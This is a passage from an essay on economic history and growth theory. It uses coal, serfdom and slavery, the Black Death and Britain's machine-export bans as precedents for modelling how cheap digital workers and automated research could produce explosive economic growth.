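| 1850–1859 | 1,689.1 | 92% | 96.5 |

Wrigley calculates how much woodland could have supplied the same heat as England's coal every year without shrinking. In 1700 England mined about 2.2 million tons of coal, which would have taken 2 or 3 million acres of woodland to replace. By 1800 the figure was 11 million acres, more than a third of the country. (Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* gives 15 million for the whole of Britain.) The 1800 figure is about one acre for each ton of yearly output. At that rate, England's yearly output in the 1850s, nearly 52 million tons, would have required woodland covering more than one and a half times the area of England.

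Coal use grew by about 1.7% a year between 1560 and 1800, according to Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*. At that rate it doubled about every 41 years, which was faster than population growth but much slower than the recent growth in computer chips. For most of that time coal supplied only heat. Households burned more than half of it until the end of the seventeenth century, and salt makers and dyers used it to heat pans and vats. Mechanical work depended mainly on muscle until inventors developed an effective steam engine, which turned heat into motion. The table also overstates how much work coal did, because it counts the energy that went into engines and animals rather than the work that came out, and early steam engines wasted almost all their fuel.

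Once steam engines existed, investment could increase their number. They pumped water out of mines that produced the coal and iron for more engines, the kind of loop Butler later had in mind. But the loop always depended on people to cut the coal, shape the parts and feed the boilers, so an owner who wanted twice as many engines also needed more miners, smiths and stokers.

Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) report that economists and historians are divided over how much coal contributed to Britain's growth. Coal had been there throughout human history, so its existence can't explain why industry took off when it did. Plentiful fuel also didn't always produce an industrial revolution. Wrigley notes that the Netherlands, where people burned a great deal of peat, used far more energy per head than other European countries in the sixteenth century, but it was not the first to industrialize. Farming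 also contributed to Britain's growth, by freeing many more people to work in industry and trade. England's population roughly doubled between 1600 and 1800, from 4.2 million to 8.7 million, while the number of farm workers hardly changed, so their share of the workforce fell from about 70% to under 40%.

Wrigley's case is strongest as an explanation of why growth, once it had started, didn't stop as it had in earlier episodes, a narrower question that he says historians have neglected. The woodland figures make it hard to see how Victorian industry could have run on wood.

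The coal case is good evidence that a new resource base can remove a limit that well-informed people thought permanent. Adam Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected scarce land to end growth, at a time when coal was already supplying most of England's energy. But digital workers would have to remove a shortage of labor, rather than the shortage of land that coal removed. Steam engines made labor more valuable in the long run because they supplied power while people still supplied the skill.

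### Free land and coerced labor

Buying people, or forbidding them to leave, is a much older way to get workers without raising them. In *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969), the economist Evsey Domar asked why landowners do this in some places and not others. He hypothesized that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two can.

Suppose a family on empty land can grow ten sacks of grain a year and needs four to live. A landlord who wants to hire the family has to offer ten sacks, since it would otherwise farm for itself, and so the landlord keeps nothing. Even if landlords own all the land, they will bid up pay against each other as long as peasants are scarce. But if the government forbids the family to move, the landlord can leave it four sacks and take six. Now let the population grow until land is so scarce that one more family adds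 only four sacks to the harvest. A free worker then costs no more than a serf, so landlords gain nothing by owning people. The peasants "become free provided they stay poor", as Domar puts it, and the landlords live on rent instead.

He based this on Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. The Moscow government was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers with estates. It also conquered the Volga region, and peasants left the center for the better soil there. The soldiers had land but too few peasants to farm it, and great magnates lured away those who remained. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move. As late as the nineteenth century, Russian novelists described a landowner's wealth by the number of "souls" he owned and seldom mentioned his acres.

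The American South fits the hypothesis so well that Domar found the fit embarrassing. Between about 1500 and the 1860s, slave traders forced some 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas, and close to 2 million of them died on the way. Colonists used enslaved labor to profit from land they had taken from Native Americans. In the Caribbean sugar colonies, deaths outnumbered births, so planters kept buying captives. In the United States, the enslaved population grew from 0.7 million in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860, mainly through births. That growth rate, about 2.5% a year, is close to the fastest of any large human population.

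Domar admits that free land alone doesn't produce slavery. The American North had plenty of free land but was farmed by families, so politics decides which two of his three conditions hold. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018), an article on serfdom in Bohemia, describes critics who go further. Michael Postan and, later, Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued that scarce labor weakened serfdom in western Europe, because peasants could find vacant farms or jobs in town. Robert Brenner denied that the ratio of land to labor explained serfdom at all, since similar population changes came before its decline in the west and its spread in the east. Conning, in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, later turned Domar's idea into a formal model in which the outcome also depends on technology and on who owned the land to begin with.

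Evidence from Bohemia gives Domar some support. Records of more than 11,000 villages in 1757 show that landlords extracted more forced labor where land was plentiful relative to workers. The villages had similar laws, so comparing them is fairer than comparing England with Russia. Scarce labor gives landlords a reason to coerce workers, but whether they succeed depends on how united they are and whose side the government takes.

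Slavery is the closest of these cases to digital labor in that an investor could buy a worker with full human abilities and keep everything that person produced beyond subsistence. But a purchase only moved an existing worker. A family elsewhere had raised each captive, and the many deaths in the trade left the world with fewer workers. Enslaved people also wanted to be free, and owners spent heavily to prevent escape and revolt.

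Domar's reasoning implies that if digital workers were plentiful, nobody would gain much by forcing humans to work. But humans would also lose some of the bargaining power that scarce workers have when they are free to leave.

### The Black Death

Plague reached England in 1348, and by the mid-fifteenth century repeated outbreaks had cut the population roughly in half. In the Malthusian model, wages should then have risen.

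Real wages rose after the plague, but this took several decades because prices rose too. The best-known series, which Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins published in 1956, compares the daily pay of builders in southern England with the price of food, fuel and cloth. By this measure, real wages about doubled between the years before the plague and the middle of the fifteenth century. Those gains were gone by around 1600, when the population had recovered, and real wages didn't return to their fifteenth-century level until the later nineteenth century.

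The doubling is much more than the Malthusian formula predicts. With land's exponent at one third, halving the population should raise income per person by only about 26%. Part of the difference may arise because the series records builders' daily pay but not how many days they worked. Wages can also rise more than average income when land and labor are poor substitutes, because part of the landlords' share of income then goes to workers. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

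Landowners tried to hold wages down. A royal ordinance of 1349 and a statute two years later ordered laborers to accept their old pay, but employers desperate for labor broke the law along with the workers. Domar's hypothesis does worst here, as he concedes, because land had suddenly become plentiful and serfdom should have come back. He considered whether landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but England's wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. His best guess is that landowners never made a united demand of the government, because estates that had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates, while those that had lost few wanted to keep them.

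The episode suggests that, conversely, a sudden abundance of workers would lower wages, as population growth did in the sixteenth century. But those additional people had to live off the same fields as everyone else. Digital workers would not need food and could help build the machines they use, so humans might have more in total even if their wages fell.

### Britain's ban on exporting machines

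A government may try to contain a new source of work that threatens somebody's position, as Britain did for more than a century. Parliament passed its first law against exporting textile machinery in 1695 and a law against luring craftsmen abroad in 1718. Some later laws were a response to men like John Holker, an exile born near Manchester who, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, spent several decades collecting English tools and recruiting English workmen for the French government. By 1786 the bans covered equipment for metalworking, papermaking, glass, pottery and leather, and in 1799 Parliament extended them to the recruiting of coal miners.

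*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977), a study based on the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement, finds that Britain's export controls became increasingly contradictory and harder to enforce between 1780 and 1843, despite the ingenuity of officials. In 1817, a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck wrote to his mother from Boston that American customs officers had asked how he got out of England with his tools without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line from a satirical poem that blames such an oath on whoever demands it, and the officers laughed and wrote it down. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's article, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

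Many British manufacturers also opposed the ban on exporting machinery. According to *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* from Grace's Guide, it shut them out of foreign markets and gave other countries a reason to develop their own machines. Parliament allowed craftsmen to emigrate from 1824 and ended the export ban in 1843.

The ban was meant to keep other countries from getting the machines, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a government could have stopped their use at home. For digital workers, the comparison fits trained programs, which are easier to smuggle than looms, better than it fits the equipment for making chips. The blog points out that this equipment is much harder to copy than a spinning jenny, because it has thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from other countries, and that modern states can punish smugglers more effectively.

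The abolition of slavery and the slave trade shows that people can stop a profitable source of labor. Britain outlawed its part in the trade in 1807 and used its navy against other countries' slavers. Slavery ended in the United States in 1865, although Domar found no good evidence that it had been dying out. Abolition took decades of campaigning and, in the American case, a civil war.

### What no earlier source of work combined

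Farming and coal changed growth the most. Farming multiplied the number of people, slowly at first, and coal let industry keep expanding after wood would have run short. Horses supported both farming and industrial economies but did not bring a new rate of growth. The plague raised wages for a few generations. Historians still argue over how much slavery added to growth.

In the largest changes in who held land, Europe's foragers lost theirs to people who could get more food from it, and Native Americans lost theirs to colonists who then used enslaved Africans to work it. In Russia, the government handed out land and then tied the peasants to it. Coal made land less of a constraint without any comparable transfer, so a new source of work can raise growth without dispossessing anyone. It can also dispossess people while adding little to growth.

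| Source of work | What limited its numbers | What human work it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Farming families | Land and births | All of it |
| Draft horses | Feed and the pace of breeding | Pulling and carrying |
| Steam engines | Coal, iron and human labor | Supplying power |
| Enslaved people and serfs | Births and capture | All of it |

Human births limited the supply of workers wherever the work required human skill. Investment could increase the supply of horses and engines much more freely, but people had to direct them. A digital worker as defined here would have human skill and also multiply through investment, a combination that none of the historical cases had.

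Domar writes in a footnote that people who bred slaves for sale could expect to do very well. Land was abundant and humans can have only so many children, he reasons, so supply never caught up with demand. For generations, the price of an enslaved worker could stay far above the cost of raising one. If factories could make workers, investors would respond to the same gap by building more until it closed.

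## Growth when workers can be built by investing output

The weaving village could grow without inventing anything because its savings bought workers as well as looms. The village was an extreme case, since extra looms produced nothing without extra weavers. In real economies, extra equipment raises output even without extra workers, but each addition raises it by less than the one before.

### Ten years with and without machine workers

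Suppose a country of 100 people has 300 units of equipment, makes 100 units of output a year and saves a fifth of it. If output rises with the 0.3 power of equipment when labor stays fixed, which is roughly how economists describe rich countries, doubling the equipment raises output by only 23%.

Suppose a second country, otherwise identical, can buy machine workers. Two units of savings pay for a machine worker and its equipment, which together make 1 unit a year. In the formula Y = AK + BL, A is therefore one half, and BL is the 100 units that people still make with their old equipment.

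| Year | Output with more equipment only | Output with machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 110 |
| 2 | 104 | 121 |
| 5 | 109 | 161 |
| 10 | 118 | 259 |

Technology does not change in either country. Growth in the first slows from 2% to 1.4% a year over the decade and keeps slowing, while growth in the second stays at 10% a year, which is the saving rate times A.

The first country resembles the world so far. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, the capital stock has grown about as fast as output since the Industrial Revolution, but only about a quarter of all income goes to capital. More machines per worker therefore explain only a small part of the rise in incomes, and better technology explains most of the rest.

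Wear makes a large difference to both countries. If 5% of equipment wears out each year, output in the first country never gets above 113, because at that level all savings go into replacing worn-out equipment. Growth in the second country gradually falls to 5%. But if machine workers last only five years, so that a fifth of them wear out annually, the second country also stops growing, at an output of 200. Growth continues only if the saving rate times A exceeds the rate of wear. This condition matters for digital workers because computer chips don't last long.

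Another condition is that a robot in a well-equipped factory can make more than one robot before it wears out. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which making robots takes labor, and robots are worse at it than people. Suppose a robot does half as much of this work as a person. If a person in such a factory can make three robots in the time one robot lasts, a robot can make one and a half, and the robot population can grow by itself. If a person can make only one and a half, a robot makes three quarters of its own replacement. Robots then raise the limit on output once, but the limit still depends on human labor.

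Machines must also be able to take over the work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models this ability as growing with the amount of data. Accumulating both capital and data produces growth without limit, because data lets capital take over more of the work, but accumulating either alone produces only finite growth. The second country's steady 10% growth depends on the assumption that machines can already do everything.

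### Hanson's jump from 4% to 45%

Hanson estimated in 2001 how much faster a real economy might grow. His formula treats computers separately from other capital:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, not the number of machines that a machine can build. L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is everything else people invest in, including education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. Hanson chose 0.25 for labor, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital. He assumed that the population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years.

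Labor in the model is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Nobody builds such machines while they cost too much. Once they are cheap enough, they do nearly all the labor, and the combined exponent on computers rises from 0.02 to 0.27. Hanson calculates the growth rate by adding up the sources of growth and dividing by one minus the sum of the exponents of the inputs that investment can increase.

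| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Better general technology | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| More people | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cheaper computers | 0.7 | 9.4 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Divided by | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% |

Cheaper computers account for nearly all of the increase in the sum. The divisor falls because investment can now increase labor too, so each gain in output leads to larger further gains.

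The 45% depends mainly on falling computer prices. If those prices stayed constant, growth would rise from 2.9% to only 4.3% under the same formula. If general technology also stopped improving, growth after the change would eventually stop. This is because Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all the inputs raises output by only 71%. The exponents add up to less than 1 to allow for scarce inputs such as land. Trammell and Korinek's formula has no such shortfall, so their machines can keep multiplying without progress of any kind.

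That part of the forecast has held up well. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold over nine years, which means the price of computation halved about every 1.7 years.

Hanson also assumed that people can produce capital instantly and that it never wears out. These assumptions matter because growth of 45% takes an enormous amount of investment. If investors discount the future by 3% a year and have the simple preferences Hanson gives as an example, then on his figures the interest rate would be about 48%, and people would put roughly 73% of output into new capital, up from about 31% before the change. Replacing worn-out equipment would require even more investment, and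 so much construction could hardly happen without delays.

In a more gradual version of the model, jobs differ in how much better people are at them than computers. If this advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters within four years. This assumes output per person grows by 22% a year. Keeping some jobs for humans slows growth, but not by much. With a labor exponent of 0.05 for those jobs, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

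In one version of Hanson's model, technology and computer prices improve with production experience instead of at a fixed pace. Lowering the exponent on human labor from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate. Because the results are so sensitive to this exponent, the model is of little use for predicting an exact rate.

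Hanson had earlier projected that the world economy would double every one to two years starting around 2025, when he also expected computers with the power of a human brain to become cheap. On some estimates of the brain's computation, such computers did become cheap at about that time, but the economy has not started growing that fast. In Hanson's model, cheap hardware leads to such growth only if the machines can also do human work.

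### How cheap a digital worker has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap digital workers would have to be for growth to pass 30% a year. Their model has constant technology and constant returns, so doubling the workers and the equipment doubles output. Investors divide their savings between digital workers and other capital. Using figures for the United States in 2019, they find that growth passes the threshold if

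c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the price of a digital worker who can replace one human worker and s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20%, the price has to be about $15,000 or less.

At that price, investors would give each digital worker about $6,400 of other equipment, bringing the total cost to $21,400. Each equipped worker would produce about $32,000 a year, much less than an American worker does today, because it would have so little equipment. Saving a fifth of that output would provide about $6,400 a year, or 30% of $21,400, so the number of workers and their equipment could grow by 30% a year. In the notation used for the two countries, A is about 1.5.

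Investors would start buying digital workers at a much higher price. A machine that never wore out and could do any job would be worth buying at up to about $900,000, if we apply Trammell and Korinek's formula for when robots become worth building to the same American figures. At that price, accumulation alone would give growth of only 1.7% a year. Digital workers could therefore become common while growth stayed at an ordinary rate.

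To estimate the actual price of a worker, Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that software will one day be as efficient as the human brain. They used Joseph Carlsmith's best guess from 2020 that the brain does 10^15 operations a second. Nvidia's H100 chip, priced at $30,000, could do about four times as many. Assuming that the chip runs at 40% of its capacity for three years and uses another $30,000 of energy, they calculated a price of $15,000 per worker, just low enough for a saving rate of 20%.

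But this is the yearly cost of a brain's worth of computation, whereas their formula requires the purchase price of a worker. By their figures, the chip alone would cost about $19,000 per worker, and the required saving rate would be 23%.

The same calculation with 2026 hardware gives a cost of between $15,500 and $17,500 per worker, close to the original figure. A Vera Rubin rack, which holds 72 chips, can do 1.26 × 10^18 operations a second at the 8-bit precision Erdil and Besiroglu used, according to NVIDIA. At 40% of capacity, it could run about 500 brains on Carlsmith's best guess. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack costs about $7.8 million, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*, while Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* mentions prices of up to $8.8 million.

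Erdil and Besiroglu note that higher estimates of the brain's computation reach 10^16 operations a second, and that with this figure explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The table gives the result for both estimates at the lower 2026 price, before accounting for wear.

| Digital worker | Price | Saving rate needed for 30% growth | Growth if people save 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 operations a second | $15,500 | 20% | 29% |
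| The same, with a $100,000 robot body | $115,500 | 83% | 7% |
| 10^16 operations a second | $155,000 | 102% | 6% |

At the higher estimate, growth couldn't reach 30% even if people saved everything they produced. The robot body is priced at about $100,000, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu cite for a welding robot. They left robot bodies out of their calculation because mass production might make them much cheaper.

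The calculation also assumes that each simulated brain runs day and night. A person works perhaps 2,000 of the year's 8,766 hours, so hardware running continuously could do the work of more than four people. In jobs where the time of day doesn't matter, this would lower the price at the higher estimate to about $35,000 per human worker replaced, and the necessary saving rate to 36%.

Wear slows growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu mostly ignore it. They say that if everything wore out at 30% a year, a saving rate of 40% would still be enough. If chips lasted five years, growth in the first row would fall from 29% to about 15%. At the higher estimate, the digital workforce would shrink, because each $155,000 worker would produce about $65,000 a year, of which people would save $13,000, while replacing a fifth of its chips would cost $31,000.

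Electricity would matter less than chips. Nvidia puts 40,000 of its new chips in a data center that draws 100 megawatts. On Carlsmith's best guess, each worker would draw about 360 watts, which would cost a little over $300 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

Erdil and Besiroglu expected the price of hardware to halve every 2.5 years, making it ten to a hundred times more cost-effective in a decade or two. Software is also improving. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year, though part of the fall came from economic forces rather than better technology. If prices for doing whole jobs fell as fast as prices for passing tests, a year or so would be enough to cancel the difference between the two estimates of the brain's computation.

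But demand for digital workers would raise the price of the chips they run on, an effect Erdil and Besiroglu admit they left out. Memory already makes up about $2 million of the rack's estimated price, which PC Gamer reports is more than five times what it cost in the previous generation.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that someone can write software as efficient as the brain. Erdil and Besiroglu don't strongly endorse the result, because the calculation makes so many simplifications. It shows that explosive growth is possible without further invention at prices close to today's, but the result is far from robust, since doubling the price of a worker divides the growth rate by 1.6.

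### More of the same goods

If the world's population doubled and everyone worked as before, output might double too, but nobody would be richer. Growth that comes from adding digital workers could also fail to make people much better off. Digital workers don't buy groceries or go on holiday, so humans would have to consume more and more for output to keep rising. Without new inventions, a family that already had ten cars could get an eleventh, but it wouldn't gain much from having more of what already exists.

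Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this objection. They expect explosive growth to be much harder to achieve if AI can't speed up research. But they argue that people could still consume far more without any new technology. In most countries, raising the average person's standard of living to that of the richest residents would multiply output many times over, using only goods and services that some people already enjoy.

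This reply works well for things like medical care, private teaching and comfortable houses, which are expensive largely because they take so much skilled labor. It is weaker for things that are valuable because few people can have them, such as a house on a famous beach. Even so, the room for growth would last for some time, since growing a hundredfold at 30% a year takes about 18 years. The objection therefore seems to limit how long explosive growth could last without invention, rather than whether it could start.

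People could also use the extra output to build more factories or weapons, for example, instead of consuming it themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the physical expansion of industry from growth in measured output, and argues that industry could expand greatly even if measured output did not. The number of factories and robots may matter more for political power than the value consumers put on their products.

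### Whether people would save enough

A saving rate of 20% is ordinary. Erdil and Besiroglu note that Western countries have saved about that much, and Japan, China and Singapore considerably more. But people might save more or less once machines did most of the work.

In Trammell and Korinek's model, the interest rate equals A, since anyone can buy a machine and keep what it makes. With Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, a saver would earn about 150% a year before wear. This return rewards saving, but it also makes people richer, so they can afford to spend more now. How much they save depends on η, which measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Consumption grows at the interest rate minus the rate at which people discount the future, all divided by η. With η at 2 and a discount rate of 3%, consumption would grow by about 73% a year, and people would save about half their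 income. Even with η at 4, they would save about a quarter.

These figures suggest that people who own machines would save enough, but people without savings can't respond to a high return. Total saving depends on who receives the income. Suppose wages are 60% of income and workers save 5% of them, while owners of capital save 30% of the rest. Total saving is then 15% of income. If machines move a third of wages to the owners, saving rises to 20%. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly from capital save more than people who live mainly from wages.

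The shift of income from wages to owners of capital could also reduce saving. In some models, retired people own most of the capital and spend much of their income, while young people save from their wages. If workers in the same example save 20% of their income and owners save only 5%, moving a third of wages to the owners lowers total saving from 14% to 11% of income.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without human workers' savings. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of capital and digital workers cover all the investment that further automation needs. Before that point, automating too fast can undermine further automation, because it cuts the wages that pay for part of the next machines. A step in automation can help an economy stay past breakaway even if it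 lowers total output, as long as it moves enough income to the people whose savings pay for machines.

The model fixes how much people save from each kind of income, so it can't be used to predict how owners would behave. But it shows that an economy can have machines that are good enough and cheap enough to multiply and still lack the savings to start building them, a problem that the steady growth formulas don't reveal. Governments could influence this, for example by investing tax revenue in machines or by taxing the profits of those who own them.

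### Time to build

Savings take time to become working machines. Erdil and Besiroglu put American output at about $20 trillion a year. Spending a fifth of that on digital workers at $15,500 each would buy about 260 million in one year, more than the whole American workforce. They would draw around 90 gigawatts of power. No chip industry could supply that many in a year, however much money people had saved.

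Erdil and Besiroglu model the delay by letting actual investment catch up only gradually with what people want to invest. If 1/η′ is the average delay in years, the growth rate becomes

(η′/2) × (√(1 + 4sA/η′) − 1)

With sA at 0.3, growth would be 30% a year without delays. An average delay of one year reduces it to 24%, two years to 21%, a little over three years to 18.5% (about 62% of the original rate), and five years to 16%.

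They conclude that delays can safely be ignored because other uncertainties are larger. That is reasonable if the question is whether growth would be much faster than today, but not if it is whether growth would reach 30%, because their central case only just reaches that threshold. With an average delay of a little over three years, people would have to save 40% of output instead of 20% to get back to 30% growth.

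China's growth, the fastest of any large economy so far, gives some idea of what construction can achieve. Its economy grew around 10% a year for a long time and about 15% at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling the peak rate is plausible when AI can help with the building. China was catching up, so it could buy or copy machines that other countries had already developed. An economy of digital workers could also copy existing designs, but it would need far more chip plants and power stations than anyone has ever built. Until machines could do all the construction, it would have to wait for people to build them.

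## Growth when the new workers also do research

So far the digital workers have only made more of what people already know how to make. If they could also do research, they might find better chip designs, cheaper ways to build power stations and software that gets more work out of every chip. Extra output would pay for more chip plants, and so for more digital researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. Human populations once grew through the same loop, because extra output let people raise more children, who grew up to have ideas of their own. That loop stopped when birth rates fell.

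Such a loop can speed up or die out, depending on how much technology improves when more researchers work on it.

### Returns to research

Returns to research, written *r*, are the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. If *r* is one third, permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually raises technology by 26%. Progress speeds up at first, but the researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner, so the growth rate gradually returns to its earlier level.

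The usual estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares how fast technology improved with how fast research effort grew. It found that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The working-paper version estimates that in the American economy as a whole, the growth each researcher contributes fell by 5.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so Americans had to double their research effort that often to keep technology improving at the same speed.

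Technology improved by about 1.5% a year over that period. Each researcher's contribution fell by 5.3% a year, so research effort would have had to grow by 5.3% a year to keep that pace steady. Dividing 1.5 by 5.3 gives an *r* of about 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.32 from the published version, so one third is a reasonable approximation. The value varies widely between industries.

| | Yearly fall in research productivity | *r* |
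|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 0.3 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 5 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 0.14–0.22 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 0.16–0.26 |
| Listed firms' sales, three decades | 11.1% | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet *r* is far higher for chips because they improved by about 35% a year while research effort grew by only about 7%. Demand for better chips was so strong that firms kept adding researchers even as each one achieved less.

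The economy-wide figure could be too low. Bloom and his co-authors mention that established firms may have shifted toward research that protects their market position, which would increase research effort without improving technology much.

### The condition for hyperbolic growth

Let A stand for the level of technology, as in the Malthusian formula, and K for everything that investment can add to, including digital workers. Then

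Y = A·K^a

where *a* is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%.

Suppose people always spend the same fractions of output on K and on digital researchers, so that both double when output doubles. Twice as much K multiplies output by 2^a. Twice as much research eventually multiplies technology by 2^r. Together they multiply output by 2^(r + a). If r + a equals 1, one doubling pays for exactly one more. If it is less than 1, each round of growth is smaller than the last. But if

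r + a > 1

then each doubling pays for more than another doubling, and growth accelerates.

To see why this growth is hyperbolic, suppose also that twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If K keeps pace with output, the growth rate of technology, g, then changes each year by

(1/(1 − a) − 1/r) × g²

The bracket is positive exactly when r + a is greater than 1. Because g is squared, doubling the growth rate makes it rise four times as fast, as in Kremer's model.

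With *r* at 0.32, *a* has to exceed 0.68. In rich countries today it is about 0.3, because investment adds equipment but not people. If digital workers could do every job, only land and other natural resources would remain outside K. These earn less than 5% of income, which would put *a* above 0.95. Hanson's more cautious exponents add up to 0.77. Both figures exceed 0.68. Trammell and Korinek note that if *a* is 1, so that doubling K doubles output, any positive *r* is enough.

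Barely clearing the threshold doesn't make growth fast. In Hanson's model, output grows by 4.3% a year if computer prices stay constant and technology improves by 1% a year. If digital researchers produced that 1%, the formula above implies that the growth rate would take about 40 years to double and another 20 to double again. A sudden tenfold rise in the rate of discovery would shorten the 40 years to four. So the speed of the explosion, as opposed to whether it happens, depends heavily on how abruptly the research workforce expands.

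Trammell and Korinek describe a result by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which growth can be hyperbolic even if production and research both still need people, as long as the exponents on machines are high enough. If 1% more machines adds only 0.5% to research effort, the condition becomes r/2 + a > 1, and *a* has to exceed 0.84.

### Automating research but not production

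Suppose digital workers can do research but can't build houses or look after patients. Output then equals technology times the number of human workers, so digital workers affect output only through the ideas they contribute to technology.

If the population grows by 1% a year and a fixed share of people do research, research effort also grows by 1%. With *r* at one third, technology and income per person grow by a third of a percent. (Actual growth has been faster because the number of researchers has grown much faster than the population, which can't go on forever.) If people instead buy digital researchers with a fixed share of output, research effort grows as fast as output, which is the growth of technology plus that of population. Writing n for population growth,

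g = r × (g + n), so g = n × r/(1 − r)

With *r* at one third, automating research raises long-run growth of income per person from a third of population growth to half of it. If the population grows 1% a year, income per person grows 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%, which is not explosive. If the population stops growing, progress eventually slows toward zero whether or not research is automated.

However, the long run could be far off. Trammell and Korinek note that spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of American output, so the number of digital researchers could grow a lot before a shortage of people to build chips limits it. If the switch raises research effort a hundredfold for any given level of output, then by the same equation technology eventually improves tenfold. At 1.5% a year, a tenfold improvement would take about 150 years.

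Digital researchers might also use the surge to invent machines that can do the remaining jobs. Production would then no longer depend on people, and the faster growth could continue. Trammell and Korinek think this is how a temporary acceleration could become permanent in practice. This seems a better reason to care about automated research than its small effect on long-run growth.

### Why digital researchers might achieve more

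The estimate of one third describes human researchers, whose average ability may have fallen as more people entered the profession. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who estimate that *r* would be about three fifths without this effect. A laboratory that can copy its best researcher can expand without adding less able ones. With *r* at three fifths, automating research alone would raise long-run growth to one and a half times population growth, and full automation would need an *a* of only 0.4.

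Human researchers also communicate slowly, by talking and writing. A larger budget can pay for more of them, but it can't give them bigger brains. Digital researchers could increase in both size and number, and a system that holds more ideas at once might find useful combinations that no person would notice.

If *r* is above 1, research can explode even without automated production. The figure for chips is 5, although Trammell and Korinek warn that this assumes the industry gained nothing from discoveries made elsewhere. Software may also be above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Better software lets the same chips run more digital researchers, who then improve the software further.

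Diminishing returns would presumably end such a burst eventually. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Tom Davidson estimated in 2025 that the burst would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, but could compress as many as ten. At recent rates, three years of software progress would allow the chips that run 10 million digital workers to run about 270 million.

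But most of the economy isn't software. If research effort in every field rose 27-fold and *r* stayed at one third, technology would eventually improve threefold. On the corn figures, it would improve only about 1.6- to 2.1-fold.

Fields of research can also help one another, as better software speeds up chip design and better chips speed up everything else. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model both these links and the extra research that higher output pays for. In a simple simulation, they find that automating all software research and 5% of research in other fields is enough for growth to become infinite within six years. The 5% is enough only because software improves so quickly in the simulation.

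### Why they might achieve less

Ten thousand engineers can't double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, usually several times. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models leave out this limit and allow progress to become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers.

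AI research has the same problem. More chips allow more experiments at once, but some steps in each training run must wait for earlier ones. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work. Copies of an AI may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their records directly, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

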